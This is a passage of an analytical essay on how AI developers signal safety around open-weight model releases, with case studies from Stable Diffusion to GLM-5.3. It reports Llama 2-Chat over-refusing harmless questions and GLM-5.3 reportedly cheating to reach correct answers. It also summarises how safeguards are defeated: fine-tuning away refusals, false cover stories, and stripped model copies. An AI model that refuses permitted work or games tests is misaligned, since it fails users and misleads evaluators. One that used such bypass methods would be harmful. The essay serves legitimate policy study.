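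One of the study's cases is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a comparable product. The study treats this as an installment cost.

None of the four works automatically. Hiring outside testers is a sunk cost, but regulators learn nothing from it if careless developers hire them as readily as careful ones. Tying hands works only if someone punishes broken promises, and the companies that missed their Seoul commitments kept operating much as before.

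A sender's intentions can also change after it sends the signal. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem. They write about governments trying to reassure rivals, but the problem also applies to developers, which can get new owners or run short of money. Open weights have an advantage here, because a new chief executive can abandon a promise about the next model but can't put hazardous documents back into the training data of a model that is already public. Data filtering is therefore better evidence about a particular release than a policy is about future ones.

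### Scores that measure something else

Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, and some of these scores depend more on computing power than on the developer's care. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single general capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

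MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That was higher than the average correlation among the ordinary tests, which was 0.68. MT-Bench scores were just as closely related to the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore improve its apparent alignment by training a bigger model, and a regulator who rewarded the score would mostly reward rich developers. The models are old now, and other safety benchmarks may do better. But a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a useless one could have a low correlation too.

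A developer can raise refusal scores with a little cheap training. Worst-case tests, meanwhile, favor weak models. A small model may pass because it has little dangerous knowledge to recover, even if its developer was careless. A regulator who wants to learn about developers should compare those whose models are about equally capable.

### Delay as protection and as a signal

Some open-weight developers now delay or restrict their most capable releases. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

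Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, offer an explanation of delay that has nothing to do with signaling. In their model, a developer decides how many weeks to give defenders a new AI model before everyone else gets it. Defenders have to find software flaws, write patches, test them and wait for users to install them. Attackers only have to find a flaw and build a working exploit. The developer maximizes:

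U = u − cW

Here *u* is the defenders' welfare, *W* is the delay in weeks and *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer.

When both sides got a better AI model at the same time, the defenders' welfare barely changed, and attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Claude Mythos Preview on the researchers' measure. Giving defenders a head start did help. For Mythos Preview, the best delay was 24 weeks when the two sides were racing over two flaws, which brought attack frequency back to 0.27, and 12 weeks when they were racing over one. These durations are rough because Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves and took the capability figures from a panel of five AI-simulated experts. Some delay was best in 80% to 95% of the simulations they ran to allow for uncertainty in those figures.

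No regulator in this model tries to work out what kind of developer it faces, so the model can't explain why a delay would impress anyone. But it does suggest why delay might cost careful developers less. Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer counts the defenders' welfare as its own gain. A careless developer that ignored their welfare would see only the cost of delay and release immediately. Suppose a long delay costs any developer 14 in lost business, but a careful one values the protection at 8. The net cost is then 6 for the careful developer and 14 for the careless one, so with a reward of 10 for delaying, only the careful developer would delay.

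A short delay is much less convincing. Under the cost Landolt and colleagues chose, a two-week delay costs the developer a twelfth as much as a 24-week delay, and a careless developer might gladly accept that for a favorable headline. Observers can see how long the delay lasted but not what the developer did during it. The model also leaves out competition between developers. If another company publishes equally capable weights in the third week, attackers no longer have to wait, and the first company gains little by keeping its promise. *The Oracle's Gambit* is therefore more useful for explaining why a careful developer would want to delay than for predicting whether it will keep a commitment to delay.

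### Warnings that competitors also hear

A developer usually gives up more by withholding a model altogether than by delaying it, and governments notice. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public as a wake-up call for many officials. The decision also advertised the model's capabilities, and OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing." MiniMax's description of its M4 model is open to the same suspicion. Ma reports that the company restricted some capabilities in the public version while saying the model could break modern cryptographic schemes and find serious unknown flaws in widely used code.

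*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes when a developer that finds evidence of a danger will publish a verified warning. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research. Developers with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced developers that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others.

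Silence is weaker evidence of carelessness if, as in Ding's model, some developers publish nothing because they are protecting a lead. Without that motive, a regulator would normally suspect developers that could prove good results but didn't publish any. Open-weight developers have less reason to stay silent after release, because competitors can download the AI model and measure it themselves, but before release they have the same reason as any other developer.

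Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders helps. With one, 31% of advanced developers in the example report the danger, publicly or privately, and the chance that a public warning leads the competitor to speed up falls from 61% to 8%. Rewards for public warnings are riskier. Small rewards can encourage useful reports, but large ones cause so much extra racing that accidents become more likely than with no warnings at all.

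### How the measures compare

The table ranks the main measures by how much an outsider can learn about a developer from each. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has measured what each one costs careful and careless developers.

| Measure | Why a careless developer might not copy it | What outsiders can check | Value as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside worst-case test with published results | It expects to fail | The result, if the tester is independent and the attack is strong | High |
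| Withholding the model | It would lose revenue and place no value on the protection | The decision, but often not the reasons | Fairly high, though it also advertises capability |
| Filtered training data | It would have to plan before training and give up some useful knowledge | Whether the model lacks the knowledge | Moderate |
| Delay | It would lose sales | The length, but not the work done | Moderate for months, low for weeks |
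| Refusal scores | It has little reason not to | The score | Low |
| Model card without outside evidence | It has little reason not to | Some of the claims | Low |

Filtering is weaker evidence of a developer's care than withholding, because a careless developer that planned ahead could easily do it too. But filtering protects people whatever the developer's motive, and a regulator may care more about that protection than about the developer's character.

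Outside tests are a good signal only if every developer has a fair chance to take them, because otherwise a developer's absence may show only that nobody briefed it. In June 2026 a US executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In August officials told a handful of firms that they would not publish the framework for these reviews. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that other firms would not take part because they didn't know enough about it.

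### Who else is watching

Regulators supply only part of *R*. Business customers may supply more, and they have a better reason to look at refusal scores. A bank that plans to run the released model wants to know how that version behaves, and it can learn this from the score even if it doesn't care what sort of company made the model. Refusal training can therefore pay for itself through sales even if regulators learn nothing from it.

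Investors want to avoid lawsuits and bans, but they also want revenue, so a long release delay may annoy them even if it impresses a regulator. Hosts may be blamed for how people use the models they distribute, so they have a reason to ask for worst-case tests. Staff are the hardest to fool because they know which tests the company skipped. A developer that wants to recruit and keep safety researchers may have to do work that outsiders never see. Journalists can test some claims themselves, as the Financial Times did with Llama 3.3, and a failed safeguard is more newsworthy than one that works.

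A strict usage policy might reassure a hospital but lose the developer a defense contract. According to Chatham House, a national security directive in June 2026 ordered US agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict what officials may do with their products. Imbrie and colleagues warn that signals can be costly by accident in this way. If a developer keeps such a policy after losing the contract, observers have better evidence that it is committed to it.

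### A norm that carries no information

Refusal training can still matter to regulators because they notice when it is missing. Spence described job markets in which everyone meets a requirement that reveals nothing, because employers would assume the worst of anyone who didn't. In the developer example, suppose half of all developers are careful. A developer that does what everyone else does gets half the full reward, or 5, and one that omits refusal training gets nothing. Each developer pays 1 to keep 5. If *p* is the share of developers that are careful, the norm holds as long as:

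K ≤ pR

If the cost is 1 and the full reward is 10, the norm lasts as long as at least a tenth of developers are careful. While it lasts, casual users get refusals even from developers that care nothing about them. The same kind of norm could not keep every developer taking the outside test, because a careless developer would have to spend 14 to keep a reward of 5. Regulators will probably have to require that test if they want every developer to take it.

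People can also enforce a norm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers that can agree to act safely, and a competitor or an outside institution may punish those that break the agreement. Developers that never agreed escape punishment, so the threat of it works only if refusing to commit also hurts them, for example by making customers suspicious.

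The objection is that regulators may mistake conformity for evidence and relax, as Viscusi thought parents did with child-resistant caps. A regulator who knows that 95% of careful developers pass the test of the released model could easily conclude that a developer that passed is 95% likely to be careful, when the right figure in the example was 51%. Developers' control over the standards adds to the risk. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies write their own voluntary commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise all of these unilaterally.

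No one has measured whether safeguards make AI regulators complacent. Specialists seem fairly alert, since NIST attached a warning to its own results and the EU's Code of Practice mentions fine-tuning attacks. Legislators and procurement officers, who have less time and see a summary, are probably easier to reassure. A regulator can keep the benefits of refusal training as a norm without becoming complacent by requiring it from every developer and ignoring it when deciding whose models to test.

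## Five open-weight releases compared

Developers' actions around a release are better evidence of their priorities than their statements, because some of those actions lose them money or customers. A developer that wants to protect people would probably test modified copies of its models and work hardest on safeguards for the most dangerous ones. One that wants legal cover would probably write usage terms and keep records of its tests, and one that wants to look careful would probably focus on safeguards that outsiders can see. Five releases between 2022 and 2026 provide a rough test of these predictions.

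### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The accompanying software included a checker that blocked finished images it classified as sexual. Stability AI said in its announcement that the checker removed outputs "that may not be desired by the model user" and that its settings "can be readily adjusted." On that description, the checker was meant to spare users images they didn't want to see. Anyone running the model at home who wanted such images could switch the checker off, because it was a separate program.

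The checker was also narrow. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that it compared each image with 17 concepts, all of them sexual, and let violence and gore through. The license did more on paper by forbidding a list of harmful uses. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that it was people's own responsibility to use the model ethically and legally. A cheap checker, a list of forbidden uses and a statement that users are responsible look more like legal cover than a serious attempt to stop misuse.

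The company's conduct changed within three months. In September, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the White House to act on the release of unsafe models, naming Stable Diffusion. In October, Stability AI's chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that regulators and the public had told the company to focus more on security, and that many people inside the company cared about this too. In November, Stability AI released version 2.0, and this time it had filtered the training data.

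It used a classifier to estimate the probability that each training image was unsafe, and discarded every image that scored above 0.1. Mostaque said this was because an open model could not safely learn both what children look like and what sexual images look like, since users would combine the two. Many users complained angrily that the new model was bad at human bodies and no longer imitated well-known artists, although the second problem came mostly from a change in how the model processed text. Less than two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, saying that it had listened to its users and that the filter had removed too many harmless pictures of people. It raised the threshold to 0.98 for the last part of the new model's training.

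Version 2.0 is good evidence for the protection explanation. The filter addressed a severe harm, nobody could switch it off, and the company lost goodwill among the people it most needed. Stability AI retreated two weeks later, which suggests a limit to how much goodwill it was willing to lose. Political pressure may have prompted the filter, but a company that only wanted to appease Congress could have chosen a more visible measure and lost less goodwill.

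The filter had limited effect because users had a substitute that Stability AI had helped create. Runway, which had worked on the original model, had published version 1.5 in October without the stricter filter, and many users stayed with it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child sexual abuse, examined a month of posts on one dark-web forum and found 2,978 AI-generated images that broke British law. It reported that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made sexual deepfakes, not the developers of the models.

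### Llama 2

Meta's first LLaMA model had no refusal training for users to remove. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked them. On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta appeared to have done little to stop the model from helping with crime. As an example, they said that LLaMA wrote a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused.

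Six weeks later, Meta published Llama 2 as a base model that continues text and a chat model with extensive safety training. According to Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, had tried to provoke harmful answers. On one test, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. Meta also held back a 34-billion-parameter version because the company had not had time to probe it thoroughly for harmful answers.

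The dates don't fit well with signaling as the explanation for Meta's safety work, even though the senators' letter seems to point to it. Meta trained the models between January and July 2023, and the six weeks between the letter and the release were too short to recruit 350 testers and retrain a model on their findings. The letter therefore can't have caused most of the work, though the leak in March and the criticism that followed could have. The letter may still have influenced how prominently Meta described the work.

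Meta released the untuned base model in the same place as the chat model, so anyone who wanted Llama 2 without refusals could download it, and the safety training was never a barrier to a determined user. Meta had also chosen not to filter toxic text out of the training data, because that would make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Meta warned in its paper that developers should deploy the models "only after significant safety tuning is applied." This makes sense if Meta was thinking of the customers of companies that build on the model. Those companies got a safe default in the chat model, and a warning if they chose the base model instead.

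The warning would also be useful in court, as would the acceptable use policy and responsible use guide that Meta published with the weights. Meta, which had far more to lose in a lawsuit than any start-up, wrote far more of this material than Stability AI or Mistral did.

In late 2023, outside researchers Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had reduced the largest chat model's refusals to about 1% with one processor and less than $200. Ordinary users, however, complained that the model refused too much. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues gave it safe questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and it refused 38% of them outright. A developer that cared only about its users' experience would have caught some of this. Excessive refusals are what one would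 expect from a company more worried about embarrassing answers than annoying ones, which again suggests signaling.

### Mistral 7B

In September 2023, Mistral AI, a five-month-old Paris company, took the opposite approach. It posted a download link for a 7-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, a license that doesn't restrict use. Mistral announced that the version tuned to follow instructions "does not have any moderation mechanism" and invited the community to help add one. Paul Röttger, who had led the work on over-refusal, tried the model and wrote that he was shocked by how readily it followed malicious instructions.

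Two weeks later, Mistral's paper on the model described an optional safeguard, a short text that companies could place before every conversation to tell the model to behave safely. With this text, the model declined all 175 harmful requests in Mistral's test. The model's behavior didn't change unless a company added the text. Mistral therefore left the choice of safety to companies building on the model, and was at least candid about how refusals work in open-weight models.

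Mistral left the safeguard out and seems to have suffered almost no penalty, although under the signaling account customers and regulators should assume the worst of a developer that omits what everyone else includes. In December 2023 it raised €385 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft began distributing its models two months later, and by September 2025 investors valued it at €11.7 billion. We can't know which customers stayed away, but any penalty was too small to show against the growth of a company that investors saw as Europe's best hope in AI.

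The signaling explanation could still hold for either of two reasons. Refusal training may not yet have been a norm in 2023, when several other open models lacked it, so leaving it out signaled little. Mistral's audience may also have been different, since its early users were programmers who disliked refusals and found "no moderation" attractive. As the company began to sell to banks and governments, which wanted safeguards, it added a moderation service, signed the EU's Code of Practice and published filters such as Shieldstral. This timing fits the view that safeguards follow demand. It is hard to explain by growing concern about misuse, since the small model of 2023 stayed online unchanged.

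### gpt-oss

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model, then postponed it twice. In June, chief executive Sam Altman said only that researchers had found something that needed more time. In July, a week before the new date, he said the company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks after that date.

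Besides refusal training, OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology and chemistry from the training data. Its most unusual step was to attack its own model, as Eric Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary who had skilled engineers, specialized data and a large computing budget but could not train a frontier model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it expert data on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. For hacking, they had it practice on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

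OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its own closed model o3 and with open models already available, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The modified gpt-oss did worse in both biology and hacking than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High," the level at which its internal rules require strong safeguards. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other open models matched or nearly matched the modified gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. In hacking, the release added little or nothing. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, commented on the method before release.

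The usual worry about self-testing, that the developer chose a weak attack, is less of a problem here because OpenAI used the same training system that it uses for its own best models. Few criminals have anything comparable. The standards OpenAI used to judge the results are easier to criticize. It set the "High" threshold itself, and the comparison with other open models would let every developer justify a release that is no worse than the last one. The tests also cover only the attacks available in August 2025. Better tools for running AI agents can get more out of the same weights, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

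Of the three explanations, protection fits best. Training a model to be dangerous costs money, and bad results could have forced OpenAI to cancel the release and would have left a document that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it. But OpenAI also stood to gain from publishing. It had just publicly delayed a model on safety grounds, and it sells closed models to businesses and governments, so a reassuring paper was useful to it. Other parts of the release were more visible and cheaper, such as a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller model.

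Predictably, within about ten days Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, had published a version of the smaller model that behaved like an untuned base model and no longer refused requests. OpenAI had already tested the larger model in a more dangerous state, so this didn't change the estimate of the risk.

### GLM-5.3 before its release

GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company whose previous model, GLM-5.2, had already been reviewed in detail by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 known tricks for getting around refusals. When testers gave it ten long tasks that required building working exploits, without saying that the work was for a crime, it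 never refused.

Refusals that depend on how a request is worded are good at stopping people who state their intentions, and they produce good scores on tests made of such requests. That may be evidence of signaling, but Z.ai also had a legitimate reason to train the model this way. Security professionals build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and a model that refused would be useless to them. In biology, where that reason is weaker, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. The comparison favored the American models because CAISI tested them with their public filters on but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use.

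On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities," according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai made the model by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 more training on programming and hacking exercises. "Emergent" is partly right. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did not intend the accompanying jump in the ability to exploit them. Z.ai reported a rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks.

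Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks to finish its security assessment and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe three of the safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users were to have access to the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source software for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

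Most of the safeguards Z.ai had announced for GLM-5.3 ran on its own servers, so when the weights were released two weeks later, those safeguards did not apply to anyone who downloaded the model. Only the training to reject malicious tasks could carry over. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

While the main model's weights were still unavailable, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash, under a license without restrictions on use. The smaller model later built a working chain of Chrome exploits for Anthropic for about $20. If Z.ai had delayed the large model mainly to give defenders time, it would have had reason to hold back the small one too, or at least to test whether it was much less dangerous. Z.ai does not appear to have published such a test for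 either model.

The delay may also have helped Z.ai's business. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, Brand observes that developers of open models increasingly keep a few weeks of exclusive access before they publish the weights. Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. During that time, only the developer can sell access to the model, and Z.ai was already selling GLM-5.3 by subscription and through its API. A two-week delay can pay for itself, so it is an even weaker signal of care than its length suggests.

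Still, Z.ai seems to be the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case, and he took the delay as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. Concordia published a risk management framework with Z.ai three months later, so it was not a distant observer. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

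### What outside testers found

Once the weights were public, others could check Z.ai's work. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's September 17 assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier. This was a fast change from July, when American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, could not run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

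Anthropic published its own study on September 29. In its most quoted result, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%) and Claude Mythos Preview produced 56 (13.7%). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. On a separate set of 100 tasks that required taking control of a crashing program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none. In a more open-ended test, an expert used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combine them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. This took less than an hour of the expert's attention over one day.

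Z.ai's own figures support the comparison only with Anthropic's older model, Mythos Preview. Z.ai's model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview but well below the 78.0% that Z.ai reported for the newer Mythos 5.

In Anthropic's tests of the safeguards, the false cover story worked 64% of the time, another simple prompting technique worked 92% of the time, and the stripped copy worked 100% of the time. None of these worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards," and that this significantly increased what malicious actors could do.

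The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks, because Claude runs behind Anthropic's filters and nobody outside the company has the weights needed to strip its refusal training. The 100% figure would probably be much the same for any open-weight model with ordinary refusal training, including gpt-oss, so it reflects the difference between open and closed release rather than how careful Z.ai was. The 64% figure is more informative about Z.ai because a cover story tests the refusal training itself, but a fair test would have put the same stories to other open-weight models. Blanco also points out that these simulations ran no code. They measured whether the model would help, not whether the attack would have worked.

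Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. On one index of practical tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored only three points higher than GLM-5.3 but cost $2.34 per task, compared with $0.68. A government that restricted open-weight models would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. OpenAI has the same interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

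Other testers, who don't sell a competing model, mostly support Anthropic's findings. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

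Irregular's work also gives a reason to discount some scores. When it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed. A model that finds flaws by detecting changes to a familiar program may do much worse on a program it has never seen. This applies to closed models too, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

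Z.ai had spent two weeks strengthening the safeguards, but the released model still refused none of Irregular's 13 tasks, just as GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's ten. The tests differ, so the safeguards may still have improved. But if any of the extra work went into the weights, it did not make the model refuse the kind of task where it is most dangerous.

### Lambert's reply and October's attacks

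Lambert, who has helped build open models, argued on October 6 that GLM-5.3 had not led to the harm one would expect if Anthropic was right about the danger. In the passage he reprints in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared in Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed." He added that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more incidents but no step change in risk. Blanco put the point more strongly, writing that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

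The disagreement is partly about what the warnings predicted. Lambert cites the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster." A quiet month counts against that prediction, but no single month could refute Anthropic's warning that the fallout from such models "could be severe."

A month is also a short time, and the evidence is biased. Lambert notes that public reports tie most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. We would expect this even if attackers preferred open models, because developers of closed models keep records and can publish what they find, but they can't monitor a copy running on a criminal's own machine. Attackers were already trying open tools in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, when researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on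 Taiwan's government.

A run of serious flaws and break-ins followed, which some people called "Black October." On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The security firm Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws*, 2026). OpenAI said AI had found the problem before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that by October 28, hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government.

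No public account seems to connect these attacks to GLM-5.3. But they show that systems are exposed in the days between a fix's publication and its installation, and a cheap model that builds exploits would increase that risk. In October, both open-weight and closed models could help either attackers or defenders during those days.

On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming. He expects an expensive period in which companies learn to patch much faster. He still thinks finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would also have to get people to visit the page.

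His argument is about open weights in general, and it doesn't show that Z.ai's refusals worked. Within days, anyone capable of a serious attack could have had a copy with the refusals removed. If such people have gained little from the model, the reason must lie in the other steps of an attack or in defenders' use of the same tools. That would indirectly strengthen the case for removable safeguards, because the less harm determined attackers add, the larger the share that comes from casual misusers, whom a refusal can stop.

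### The predictions against the cases

Across these five releases, effort on safeguards did not rise with the severity of the possible harm, although the protection explanation predicts that it should. GLM-5.3 is by far the most dangerous of the models, and its developer, Z.ai, used only refusal training and a short delay. Z.ai had added hacking exercises on purpose and could have left them out of the version it published, though it can fairly answer that no one knows how to filter hacking out of a model that has to program well. Stability AI and OpenAI used more durable safeguards, even though their models were less dangerous in this respect.

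The effort companies put into safeguards tracks their wealth somewhat better, as the legal cover explanation predicts. Meta and OpenAI had the most to lose in court. Meta wrote the most warnings and policies, and OpenAI published the most demanding tests, though its terms for gpt-oss required little more of users than obeying the law. Mistral had the least to lose and published almost no warnings, policies or tests. However, rich companies also have more staff, more business customers and more attention from legislators, so the same pattern would appear if they were trying to look careful.

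| Release | Did the developer report testing a modified copy? | Did its terms restrict use? | Safety work that outsiders could see | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | No | Yes | An image checker | Legal cover, with some protection from unwanted images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | No | Yes | Filtered training data | Protection, under political pressure |
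| Llama 2 | No | Yes | Test scores, a long paper and a guide for companies | Signaling and protection of ordinary users, with legal cover |
| Mistral 7B | No | No | An optional safety prompt, two weeks later | None at first; later safeguards followed customers |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Hardly; a short policy asks users to obey the law | Worst-case tests, filtered data and a prize contest | Protection, which also served as a signal |
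| GLM-5.3 | No | Not for the smaller Flash version | A delay, vetted partners and announced filters | Signaling, with a brief head start for defenders |

Five selected cases cannot establish the developers' motives. These releases are famous and unusually well documented, and hundreds of lesser-known ones might look different. They also span four years in which the models, the laws and public expectations all changed, so a contrast between Mistral in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 may reflect the date as much as the company. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own publications, which can't show why a company ran a test. Internal messages about why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, or why Z.ai chose two weeks rather than longer, would be better evidence of motive than five more releases.
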